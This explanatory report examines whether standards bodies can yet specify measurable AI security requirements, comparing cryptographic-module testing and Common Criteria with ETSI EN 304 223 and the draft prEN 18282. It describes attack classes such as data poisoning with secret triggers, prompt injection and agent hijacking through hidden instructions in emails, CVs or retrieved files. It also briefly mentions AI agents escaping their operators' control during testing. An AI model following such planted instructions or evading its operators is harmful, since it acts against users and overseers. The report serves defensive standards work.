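# Measurement Science and Technical Standards for AI Security: What Standards Bodies Can and Cannot Yet Specify

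## What is a technical standard, and what does it need from measurement?

A technical standard is a document in which the members of a recognised body agree on requirements, test methods or vocabulary. Standards exist for screw threads, bicycle helmets and the certificates that web browsers check. Using one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

US, European and international standards bodies are writing standards for the security of AI systems. Security here means protection against people who try to make a system misbehave, leak confidential information or stop working. Safety is broader and includes harm that a system does without an attacker. Researchers are still working out how to measure security, so drafters cannot yet specify some of the requirements they would like to include.

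### What a standard can contain

A standard could require a company that sells an AI email assistant to list the likely threats before each release and keep the list on file. This is a process requirement, which specifies something an organisation has to do. An auditor can check it by reading the files, but the company can meet it in full and still sell an assistant that any competent attacker can turn against its users.

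A performance requirement applies to the assistant itself, which must reach a stated result in a stated test. The test needs a test method, a procedure written precisely enough for different laboratories to run it and compare results. All of this depends on a shared vocabulary, because two laboratories that mean different things by "attack" will not get comparable results, however carefully they work.

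Some documents from standards bodies contain no requirements, so an official document number doesn't show that anyone has to comply with anything. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a draft from the European standards organisations, describes how a family of other standards fits together. Its abstract states that it provides neither guidance nor requirements. The abstract also rules out any presumption of conformity, which means that meeting certain European standards counts as meeting the law until disproved.

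Performance requirements need more from measurement than other kinds do. Suppose a drafter writes that the email assistant "shall be resistant to manipulation". No product could fail that requirement as written. To make it testable, the drafter needs a defined property (manipulation by whom, and to do what?), a repeatable test, and an acceptance criterion, which is the pass mark. Without the definition, laboratories test different things under the same name. Without a repeatable test, the same assistant can pass at one laboratory and fail at another. Without an acceptance criterion, a laboratory can run the test perfectly and still not know whether to issue the certificate.

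### The vocabulary of measurement, on a bathroom scale

A construct is the property that somebody wants to know. Many bathroom scales measure two constructs, weight and body fat percentage. They measure weight much better than body fat, which they estimate by passing a weak current through the feet and measuring the resistance.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result, as when someone steps on a scale three times in a minute and it shows 72.4, 72.4 and 72.5 kg. It is also reproducible if another person weighs them on a different scale in a different house and gets 72.4 kg. Reproducibility is harder to achieve and matters more for standards, because certification depends on laboratories agreeing with one another.

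Measurement uncertainty is the stated range within which the true value is likely to lie. If a scale's uncertainty is 0.3 kg either way, a rower who must weigh no more than 72.5 kg can't be sure he has made the weight when it reads 72.4, because his true weight could be 72.7. A pass mark is only usable if the uncertainty is small compared with the distance between the results and the mark.

A scale's reading is traceable if a chain of comparisons, each with a known uncertainty, links it to the definition of the kilogram. The manufacturer checked the scale against a reference weight, a calibration laboratory had compared that weight with a more accurate one, and so on up to a national measurement institute. Without this chain, a scale can give repeatable readings that are all two kilograms off.

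The body-fat figure has a different problem. The scale estimates it from electrical resistance, which depends on how much water is in the body, so a hot day can change the reading with no change in fat. Manufacturers also use different formulas to convert resistance to a percentage. The scale may still show 21.3% every time its owner steps on it that morning, but repeated readings cannot establish construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure.

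A test of AI security is nearly always more like a body-fat reading than a weight reading, because it estimates the property of interest indirectly. A laboratory can run a fixed list of attacks a hundred times and get a very stable score, but the test is meant to measure how the system would fare against an attacker who has never seen the list. AI security also has no reference unit like the kilogram that measurements can be traced back to.

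### Cryptographic modules: a case where all three parts exist

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. US federal agencies buy modules validated under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. FIPS 140-3 validation is among the most mature forms of security testing.

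The defined property comes from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which NIST refers to in FIPS 140-3 instead of writing out the module requirements there. According to SafeLogic, a company that sells such modules, the 2012 edition sets four security levels to suit data of different sensitivity and different environments. A test therefore checks whether a module meets the listed requirements for a particular level, such as level 2, not whether the module is secure.

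A second international standard, ISO/IEC 24759, specifies the repeatable test. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), is 182 pages long, and vendors can work through it themselves before they pay a laboratory. For each requirement, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the items the tester must establish. NIST's validation programme can change both lists, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* records those changes.

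Some of the tests have clear right answers. A standard encryption algorithm has exactly one correct output for a given key and input, so a laboratory can feed a cryptographic module a long series of inputs and compare the outputs with the known answers. Any competent laboratory will get the same result.

To be validated, a module must meet the applicable requirements for its level. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says that independent accredited laboratories test the module and submit the results, the validation programme reviews them and resolves its comments with the laboratory, and the module is then listed in a public database. Validation affects federal purchasing. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a page from a security vendor, says that all remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. Federal agencies "should not include" modules on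 that list in new purchases, though existing systems may keep some of them.

A buyer can find out exactly what the laboratory tested and what counted as a pass, but validation has limits. The 2025 test standard goes with the 2025 edition of the requirements, while NIST's transition page lists the 2012 and 2017 editions, so "tested to ISO/IEC 24759" means little without a year. FIPS 140-3 also introduced formal documentation of the module's source of randomness, which supports a claim about that source but does not measure it directly. And a validated module can be part of a badly built product.

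### Common Criteria: grading the examination

Most conventional security certification doesn't meet this standard. Common Criteria, published internationally as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main scheme for evaluating IT products such as operating systems and smart cards. *Common Criteria*, an introduction from the late 1990s, describes a design in which the buyer specifies the security functions in a document called a protection profile and independently picks one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7.

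A Common Criteria evaluation assurance level (EAL) carries no information about what the product is supposed to withstand. University of Texas at Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture slides, explains that the levels define the care that went into development and the rigour of the evaluation. A certificate means that the evaluators worked carefully and in good faith, "not that the product is suitable or secure". At a higher level, a vendor pays for a more thorough examination of its own claims. The slides put an EAL2 evaluation at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and an EAL4 evaluation at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years.

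Vendors have complained about this. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Higaki of the security company Symantec objected that any software can contain vulnerabilities and that nothing in the protection profile assures a customer that the vendor has dealt with them well. The complaint is correct about what the grade means, but the article overstates the problem when it says that EAL1 to EAL4, the levels of the vast majority of products at the time, require evaluation only of the development process and the documentation. Evaluators also run functional tests and look for vulnerabilities at those levels.

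Embedded Computing Design's *Why is Common Criteria Security Certification Useful* suggests that the problem goes deeper than the design of the scheme. It compares Common Criteria with DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, and argues that a safety level can rest on failure probabilities because only technical circumstances matter, whereas in security the human factor is decisive. The comparison overstates DO-178C's reliance on failure probabilities, since that standard consists largely of process objectives. The point about the human factor still holds, because an attacker, unlike a worn bearing, can study the test report and exploit whatever the laboratory did not test.

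So an AI security standard that mostly assesses process would not be unusual. A fair comparison for AI would include Common Criteria as well as cryptographic modules.

### What the attacks are called, and what they achieve

For AI, the usual starting point for the "defined property" is a NIST report known by its number, AI 100-2. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of machine learning. They leave conventional break-ins, such as an attack on the server that hosts a model, to conventional cybersecurity. The report is a vocabulary document, voluntary, and its authors intend it to inform other standards. These are the classes that matter most here:

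| Attack class | What the attacker controls | What the attack achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | The finished model works badly in general, gets chosen cases wrong, or misbehaves when a secret trigger appears |
| Model poisoning | The model's parameters | Similar damage, which a company can inherit by building on somebody else's model |
| Evasion | The input to a finished model | A wrong answer to an input that often looks normal to a person, such as a stop sign that the model takes for a speed limit sign |
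| Confidentiality attacks | Often nothing beyond the ability to send queries | Disclosure of training data, of the model's parameters, or of its hidden instructions |
| Prompt injection | Text that reaches the model alongside trusted instructions | The model follows the attacker's instructions over those of the application's designer |
| Agent hijacking | A web page, email or file that an AI agent reads | The agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's, or on top of it |

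In the last row, "agent" means a program that uses a model to choose and take actions, such as sending messages or running code.

Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for what security engineers call confidentiality, as is common in the research field, so their scheme counts the theft of model parameters as a privacy compromise. Their glossary has no entry for agent hijacking, but the body of the report describes it as one outcome of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read. Many people use "agent hijacking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the user is the attacker in direct prompt injection and usually the victim in agent hijacking. A requirement to "resist prompt injection" that does not separate these covers two different adversaries, and a test against one may provide little evidence about resistance to the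 other.

The class name alone therefore doesn't define a property. Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by goal: to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract information, or get around the owner's restrictions on use. They sort them again by the attacker's knowledge of the system, from white-box (everything) through gray-box to black-box (little or nothing). Two laboratories that both test "evasion", one with white-box access and one without, are measuring different constructs. A definition in a standard has to specify the attacker's goal, access and knowledge together.

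That gives a drafter the first of the three parts. The report is discouraging about the second. It says the lack of reliable benchmarks for evasion and poisoning makes published results on defences "routinely incomparable", because they rest on different assumptions and methods. Even the usual measure, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions), depends on who is attacking.

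They do not attempt the third part, and decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because that depends on the application. They cite results in which certain models disclosed email addresses at rates above 8%. Whether 1% would be good enough for a hospital or a restaurant-booking service cannot be determined from that measurement, but somebody writing a standard with a pass mark would have to decide.

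Some cryptographic methods come with formal proofs of security under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparably strong proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. A new attack can make a test result for such a defence out of date.

### Who writes what

ISO and IEC, the international organisations behind the cryptographic standards above, run a joint committee for information technology called JTC 1. Two of its subcommittees matter for AI security. SC 42 writes AI standards, including the basic vocabulary and the requirements for managing AI within an organisation. SC 27 writes security standards, including the cryptographic module requirements and the ISO edition of Common Criteria. AI security falls between the two, since SC 42 has most of the knowledge of models and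 SC 27 has most of the experience in security evaluation.

In Europe, CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting harmonised standards to support the AI Act. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The draft on cybersecurity is prEN 18282. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has its own committee on securing AI, which produced the baseline security standard EN 304 223.

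Government AI institutes test models and develop methods that formal standards might later use, but they do not adopt standards themselves. The US and British institutes have jointly tested a model before its release, and the US government hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco, according to NIST. Maia Hamin of the US institute and Xander Davies of the British one also helped write the vocabulary in AI 100-2.

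NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It publishes measurement methods and guidelines, most of them voluntary, and takes part in the international committees. The US AI Safety Institute, which sits within NIST, has changed both name and direction. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025), Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

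The Commerce Department told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. It also told CAISI to evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure US dominance of international AI standards. It therefore approaches the subject with both measurement expertise and a national interest.

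The shift was deliberate. In July 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said NIST should move from evaluating risks towards standards and measurement, and take up standardised evaluations later, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. CAISI then asked industry how it measures and improves the security of AI agents, with responses due by 9 March 2026. It asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves.

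CAISI's name has since changed again, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September 2026, White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the official vocabulary. The order's text, as published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts documents agencies had already issued, so CAISI's earlier publications can keep the old name.

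It is uncertain how much the centre can do under any name. Daniel Remler, in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2026), called it a mystery that a new executive order on AI did not make CAISI at least a joint lead. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and has stopped publishing its regular assessments of models. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so that report needs some caution. The centre does still publish some work, since ExecutiveGov credits it with developing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control during training or testing.

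## What do the AI security standards, published and in draft, require?

Europe has a finished baseline standard for the security of AI systems in general, and a draft standard for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The finished standard consists mostly of process requirements and sets no numerical pass mark. The draft has a clause headed "Acceptance criteria", but the full text is for sale and the free sample ends before that clause.

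### ETSI EN 304 223

The finished standard is ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. It covers AI systems intended for deployment, including generative AI, but not systems that academics create and test only for research.

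Wired-Gov, a site that carries British government announcements, traces the content of the European standard to guidelines on secure AI development from the British and US cybersecurity agencies and to a UK government code of practice. ETSI first issued the requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. All 72 numbered provisions of that specification (ETSI, 2025) reappear in the European standard.

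The provisions come under 13 principles, which ETSI groups into five phases of a system's life:

| Phase | Principle | Provisions | Containing "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
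| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 4 | 2 | 2 |
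| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **72** | **49** | **23** |

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore all 23 provisions in the last column and still conform.

The recommendations are concentrated in the principles closest to the AI system's behaviour. Only four of the 15 provisions on human oversight, testing and monitoring contain a "shall", compared with 45 of the other 57. ETSI is much firmer about inventories, training programmes and supplier checks than about finding out what the system does under attack.

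For example, ETSI's testing principle requires developers to make sure that everything they release has been tested as part of a security assessment, and operators to test before they deploy. ETSI doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. It recommends, but doesn't require, using independent testers, checking whether a model's outputs let somebody reconstruct its training data, and repeating the security tests after a major update.

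### Who has to do what, and how much risk may remain

ETSI assigns each principle to one or more roles. The company from the previous section that sells an AI email assistant might adapt a language model it bought from somebody else. The model's maker would then be a developer, and so would the email company, because it adapts the model. The email company would also be the system operator if it ran the assistant. Anybody who controls permissions for the data the assistant uses is a data custodian. The other two groups, end-users and affected entities, are mostly people whom the others have to inform or protect.

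Each operator decides how much risk is acceptable. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires operators to apply controls to the risks they have identified, but lets them take cost into account, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". Two companies could therefore run the same assistant with very different defences and both conform.

Provision 5.1.3-2 requires a developer that cannot resolve a threat to tell the operator, who must then tell the users. So if the company cannot stop the email assistant from sometimes obeying instructions hidden in incoming mail, it can meet this provision by warning its customers. ETSI also acknowledges, in provision 5.1.3-4, that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with the controls in place. This is probably correct, but it makes a certificate harder to interpret.

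ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from traditional software, yet neither the 72 provisions nor the definitions mention it. The provision on threat modelling gives three other examples: data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The list is not exhaustive, and a competent threat analysis of an email assistant would include indirect prompt injection anyway. But if an analysis omitted it, an assessor could not cite a provision that explicitly requires it.

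### What changed between the two ETSI documents

The main change concerns references to outside documents. A standard can list normative references, which a user needs in order to apply it, and informative references, which are background reading. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the April specification, listed 21 normative references. They included a quick guide from Google, the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a software package from Nvidia, and both the second draft and the final version of NIST's AI risk management framework.

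Read literally, this made a company's conformity depend on a beta document that OpenAI could change at will. The European standard has no normative references. It moves the 21 documents to background reading and states that conformance doesn't require them. An assessor now needs only ETSI's own text, which is an improvement, but it also means ETSI doesn't require anyone to use an outside test method.

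The standard dates from December 2025, but its background reading includes the 2023 edition of NIST's vocabulary of attacks rather than the 2025 edition described in the previous section.

### The companion documents

ETSI has published or planned three companions to the standard:

- TR 104 128 is the implementation guide, with examples. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) came out in May 2025, a month after the specification and seven months before the European standard.
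- TS 104 216 covers conformance assessment, meaning how to check a system against the provisions. According to Wired-Gov, it was still in development in January 2026.
- TR 104 159 will apply the principles to generative AI. ETSI (2026), in its announcement of the standard, promised that it would cover deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright, with more prescriptive specifications "where necessary".

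The document on conformance assessment matters most here because ETSI could use it to turn a general provision into a procedure. The European standard already refers to it in the present tense, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems, but ETSI had not finished it when it published the standard. Companies therefore had requirements but no finished ETSI method for checking them.

### How an assessor would check eight of the provisions

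The eight provisions below, all of which contain "shall", illustrate the difference between checking a file and measuring a system. The third column is an interpretation, because ETSI's standard does not specify how to check each provision.

| Provision | What it requires | How an assessor could check it | Numerical pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-4 | Publish a clear and accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Read a document | No |
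| 5.2.4-2 | Record where public training data came from and how the model uses it | Read a document | No |
| 5.1.2-6 | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that its functions need | Inspect the configuration | No |
| 5.2.2-3 | Keep development and tuning in separate, dedicated environments | Inspect the configuration | No |
| 5.2.2-2 | Apply controls against attacks through the programming interface, such as a limit on the rate of queries | Inspect the configuration, then exceed the limit and see what happens | No |
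| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release cryptographic hashes for model components that others receive | Run a test: recompute each hash and compare | No, but the match has to be exact |
| 5.2.3-3 | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Read the records, or run the evaluations again | No |
| 5.1.2-2 | Design and build the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Run a test: attack the system and count the successes | No |

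None of the 72 provisions, including these eight, sets a numerical pass mark. They contain no deadline for patches, no minimum period for keeping logs and no maximum rate of successful attacks. The sample leans towards technical provisions. A random sample would include more provisions on training programmes, inventories and notices to users, and an assessor would check nearly all of those by reading documents.

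The hash provision is the closest thing here to a test of a cryptographic module. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The assessor downloads a model component, computes its hash and compares it with the hash the developer released. The comparison has one right answer, but a match shows only that the file is the one the developer meant to release, and a developer who has unknowingly trained a poisoned model can still publish a correct hash of it.

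Permissions are also quite easy to inspect. The assessor can list everything the email assistant can do in a customer's mailbox: read, send, delete and forward. The words "as required for functionality" are harder to assess, because the company decides what the functions are. If it advertises that the assistant tidies the inbox, permission to delete mail becomes necessary. The provision is still useful, because an attacker who manipulates the assistant can't make it delete mail if it lacks permission to do so.

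The company chooses the number for its rate limit. If the limit is 100 queries a minute per customer, an assessor can check precisely whether the interface refuses the 101st. Whether that limit is strict or lax depends on how many queries an attacker needs to copy the model or find a weakness, and the standard gives no figure for that.

In its provision on re-running evaluations (5.2.3-3), ETSI assumes that results are reproducible. If a model's developer reports that 2% of attacks succeeded, and the email company repeats the evaluation and gets 5%, the company has complied because it re-ran the evaluation. ETSI doesn't say how close the two results have to be, or what the company should do when they differ.

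The remaining provision, 5.1.2-2, reads most like a performance requirement, because it is mandatory and concerns what the system can withstand. But it is no more testable than "shall be resistant to manipulation", the example from the previous section. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes through specially crafted inputs, and sets no limit on the attacker's skill, knowledge or number of attempts. A strict assessor could fail every AI system on the market, because some attack will work on each of them, while a lenient one could pass any company that has a page on adversarial attacks in its design documents. ETSI accepts in provision 5.1.3-4 that risk will remain, so it cannot have intended the strict reading, but it doesn't specify how strict the assessor should be.

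In a presentation on security tests for radio equipment, ETSI (2021) separated objective tests from tests that involve human assessment. Its cybersecurity committee understood that only objective tests, with unambiguous pass or fail results, could provide legal certainty under the European rules for such equipment. EN 304 223 is a different type of document and didn't have to meet that condition. Of the eight provisions in the table, only the one on hashes comes close to meeting it. The others depend on somebody deciding what is clear, necessary, separate or sufficient.

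### Is a standard without numbers worth having?

Some numbers are missing for reasons other than immature measurement. ETSI could have required patches within 30 days, and any auditor could have checked the dates. It chose not to, presumably because the standard has to suit everyone it covers. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it as setting minimum security requirements for all stakeholders in the AI supply chain, a group that includes hospitals, banks and chatbot makers. A deadline or log period that suits one of them may make no sense for another. For resistance to attack, the drafters would also have had no agreed test on which to base a number.

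Many of the provisions are also good practice even if nobody can measure the result. Separate development environments, restricted permissions and a record of where the training data came from all limit damage or help to trace it. AI Standards Hub, a British programme that helped to gather views on the standard, expects organisations to cite it in procurement and supplier requirements, and to find it easier to produce evidence for audits. A process standard can serve these purposes well, and this one gives buyers who don't know what to ask a supplier 72 reasonable questions.

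The standard can give a buyer some confidence that a supplier has thought about attacks, kept records and told its customers about the known problems, but a company can conform without publishing how often the attacks work. The text therefore doesn't support what Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, said in the January announcement: that the work behind the standard entitles organisations to "full confidence" in the resilience and security of AI systems.

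### prEN 18282: the draft for high-risk systems

The draft European standard has a narrower scope and, at least in its table of contents, goes further into testing. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282) went out to the national standards bodies for comment on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue lists 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft is meant to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which sets the Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems.

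The draft deals only with risks that are specific to AI. The underlying servers and networks must still be secured, but other standards cover that. The boundary will not always be clear. The draft defines model theft to include copying a model "through direct access" as well as reconstructing it from its answers to queries. If a thief downloads a model from badly protected storage, the theft fits this definition but is also an ordinary break-in, and it isn't obvious which standard the provider has failed to meet.

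The requirements run from clause 5 to clause 12:

| Clause | Subject | Starts on page |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Overall framework, including required outcomes | 17 |
| 6 | Relevant circumstances: operational context, assets, deployment | 18 |
| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | 20 |
| 8 | Threats | 21 |
| 9 | Risks, including which ones to accept | 23 |
| 10 | Measures against each class of attack | 24 |
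| 11 | Verification and testing | 36 |
| 12 | Documentation | 39 |

The free sample ends partway through the definitions in clause 3, so only the headings of these eight clauses are public, though they do give the order of work. A program that ranks job applicants, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk, can illustrate that order.

The provider would begin by establishing who uses the program, where it runs, and which parts need protection (clause 6). An annex lists AI-specific assets, and the contents page marks it as normative, which means it is part of the requirements. The provider would next identify vulnerabilities (clause 7). For instance, the program reads text written by strangers, and the provider retrains it on past hiring decisions. The provider would then identify threats that could exploit those vulnerabilities (clause 8), such as an applicant who hides instructions in a CV or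 an insider who tampers with the hiring records. After that, it would decide which of the resulting risks are relevant and which it can accept (clause 9).

The draft defines risk as a combination of the size of a loss and its probability. A note adds that people may determine the probability "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively". This wording is standard in general risk management and hard to avoid, because nobody has good statistics on how often applicants attack hiring software. But it means that, of two providers of similar programs, one could rate a threat as "likely" and the other as "unlikely", and they could then choose different measures. The headings don't show how far clause 9 limits this freedom.

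### Five kinds of measure for five kinds of problem

Clause 10 is the longest of the eight, at about twelve pages. It covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws in turn, with sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each. The lists of threats and measures both come from Article 15(5).

The draft defines "detect" as identifying an attack or an attempted attack, for example by monitoring the system or looking for oddities in the data. "Control" means limiting or containing the consequences over time. If an insider corrupted the hiring records, the provider might have prevented it by restricting who could edit them. It might detect it from a sudden change in the rankings, respond by suspending the program, and resolve it by retraining on clean data. To control the consequences, it could have a person review every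 rejection in the meantime. (This is an illustration of the five headings, not a summary of what clause 10 demands.)

Unlike the other four, which are attacks, a model flaw is a weakness in the model's design or configuration. According to a note in the draft, flaws exist independently of external attacks. To detect one, the provider therefore has to find something that may have been in the model since training began, rather than watch for an outsider's actions.

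The clause covers threats to generative AI, including large language models, in a single section at the end, 10.6. That section has no subdivisions and runs roughly one page, from page 35 to the start of clause 11 on page 36, while data poisoning has five headed sections over two or three pages. The reason is probably the law, since Article 15(5) names the other problems but not prompt injection. If the applicant-ranking program uses a language model, the hidden instruction in a CV may well be the most practical attack on it.

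### Testing and the acceptance criteria

Clause 11 has headings for what a test of AI security needs: when in the life cycle to test, resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, the exploitation of models or algorithms, and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The section on adversarial testing has a subsection for "attacker knowledge assumptions". This is encouraging, but the heading doesn't show whether the draft specifies those assumptions or lets each provider choose them.

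The last section, 11.9, is "Acceptance criteria", and its content is available only in the paid text. Sections 11.7, 11.8 and 11.9 and clause 12 all begin on page 39, so the acceptance criteria for every kind of test in the draft fit on part of one page. That is enough space for a few numbers, or for an instruction that providers set and justify their own criteria, but not for a detailed set of pass marks for each class of attack and each type of system.

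Clause 11 is about four pages long, while the test standard for cryptographic modules has 182 pages. The comparison is rough, because a longer standard isn't necessarily better and some of the 182 pages cover physical hardware that has no equivalent here. But the draft has no normative references, so it doesn't make up for its brevity by requiring anyone to follow test methods in other documents. Four pages may be enough to tell a provider what kinds of test to run, but they seem too few to describe five kinds of test so exactly that two laboratories would get comparable results.

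### "Objective criteria", and the way around them

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution adequately achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. If the criteria work as described, they would be a large step beyond ETSI's standard.

The introduction then sets out four principles for interpreting the draft, the first two of which concern its scope. Principle 3 is that techniques for AI security are still evolving and are not equally mature or available for all types of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure, as long as it can justify this in the technical documentation. Under Principle 4, the draft describes measures aimed at an appropriate level of resilience and doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks.

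Principle 4 is harmless because a standard can set a pass mark without offering a guarantee. A helmet standard, for example, can set the impact speed and the largest acceleration that the test head may record, even though it doesn't guarantee that a cyclist will survive every crash.

Principle 3 is a bigger problem for anyone who wants objective criteria. Suppose the draft calls for a way to detect poisoned training records, but no available method works on the applicant-ranking program. The provider instead checks the origin of every dataset and writes a page explaining why. An assessor then has to decide whether this substitute is good enough. The criterion stays objective if the assessor can test the substitute against the goal itself, for example by planting poisoned records and counting how many get through. Without such a test, the assessor can only judge the provider's written explanation.

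On the most charitable reading, the drafters had the first case in mind. The scope attaches its criteria to goals, not to particular techniques, so in principle a substitute must meet the same criterion as the original. But a technique is often immature because nobody can measure well whether it works, so the exception in Principle 3 is most likely to apply where the criteria are weakest. These problems don't make Principle 3 unreasonable, because a standard without it would require some providers to use techniques that don't exist for their systems, and they would either ignore the standard or stop selling.

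Even the draft's central definition, which follows a recital of the AI Act, leans towards process. It defines "cybersecurity for AI systems" as the *activities* necessary to ensure that a system is resilient against malicious third parties. An assessor can list those activities, but somebody would have to measure the resilience itself.

### The same words for different attacks

The two European documents also define data poisoning differently. ETSI defines it as introducing malicious data into training datasets. CEN-CENELEC's definition includes this and adds the poisoning of data that a system uses while it runs or retrieves from elsewhere.

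Suppose an attacker adds a file containing hidden instructions to the folder that a company's assistant searches before answering questions. Under the CEN-CENELEC draft, this is data poisoning, and it also fits the definition of indirect prompt injection. Under the ETSI document, it is not data poisoning, because the file never enters a training dataset. A supplier's claim to have tested for data poisoning could therefore be true under one document and false under the other. A provider using the CEN-CENELEC draft may also have to choose between its five sections on poisoning and its single page on generative AI.

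The term "adversarial attack" has a similar problem. ETSI counts data poisoning as an adversarial attack, while the CEN-CENELEC draft ties adversarial attacks to adversarial examples, which it defines as inputs with a *small* change from what the system normally expects. That definition suits a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but it fits an email containing a paragraph of hidden instructions much less well. In either case, a laboratory would need to know how large a change can be and still count as small.

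Unlike ETSI's definitions, the CEN-CENELEC draft separates direct from indirect prompt injection, a distinction test designers can use. In direct injection, the instructions arrive in the input at the time of the interaction, and in indirect injection they arrive through documents, web pages and other data.

### ISO/IEC 27090, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The CEN-CENELEC draft adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090, the planned international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It modifies both, so the European and international definitions already differ. Either could still change, since ISO/IEC 27090 was also unpublished in May 2026, when the CEN-CENELEC draft cited it as a draft international standard (DIS). ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to help organisations recognise threats and choose responses, and isn't designed as a set of requirements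 for a product to pass.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements that organisations can be certified against. They apply to an organisation's AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which it manages its use of AI. The certificate therefore covers the organisation, not its products. The CEN-CENELEC draft lists AI management systems as a recommended organisational control in an informative annex.

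NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) is voluntary and appeared as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It takes the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as knowing what assets an organisation has, and explains what they involve when AI is present. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. The profile helps an organisation decide what to work on first, but it does not specify how a laboratory should test the result. NIST's control overlays for AI, a separate project, adapt its catalogue of security controls.

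## Which security properties can already be specified with a number?

ETSI's standard sets no numerical pass mark, but a drafter could set some today. Many would come from conventional security, since operators store and run models on ordinary computers. For the model itself, mathematicians have proved limits on how much it can reveal about any one person in its training data. They have also proved that sufficiently small changes to an image will not change a model's answer. Both kinds of proof hold only under stated conditions, and neither covers an email assistant that follows instructions hidden in a message.

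### Controls that carry over from ordinary software

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and an operator can protect it like any other valuable file. A standard can require the developer to sign the file and the server to reject any file whose signature doesn't match. To test this, an assessor changes one byte and tries to load the file. She tests access control by trying to read the weights from an unauthorized account, and logging by reading the file 20 times and counting the log entries. For encryption, a standard can specify the algorithm and key length, and require a cryptographic module validated under FIPS 140-3.

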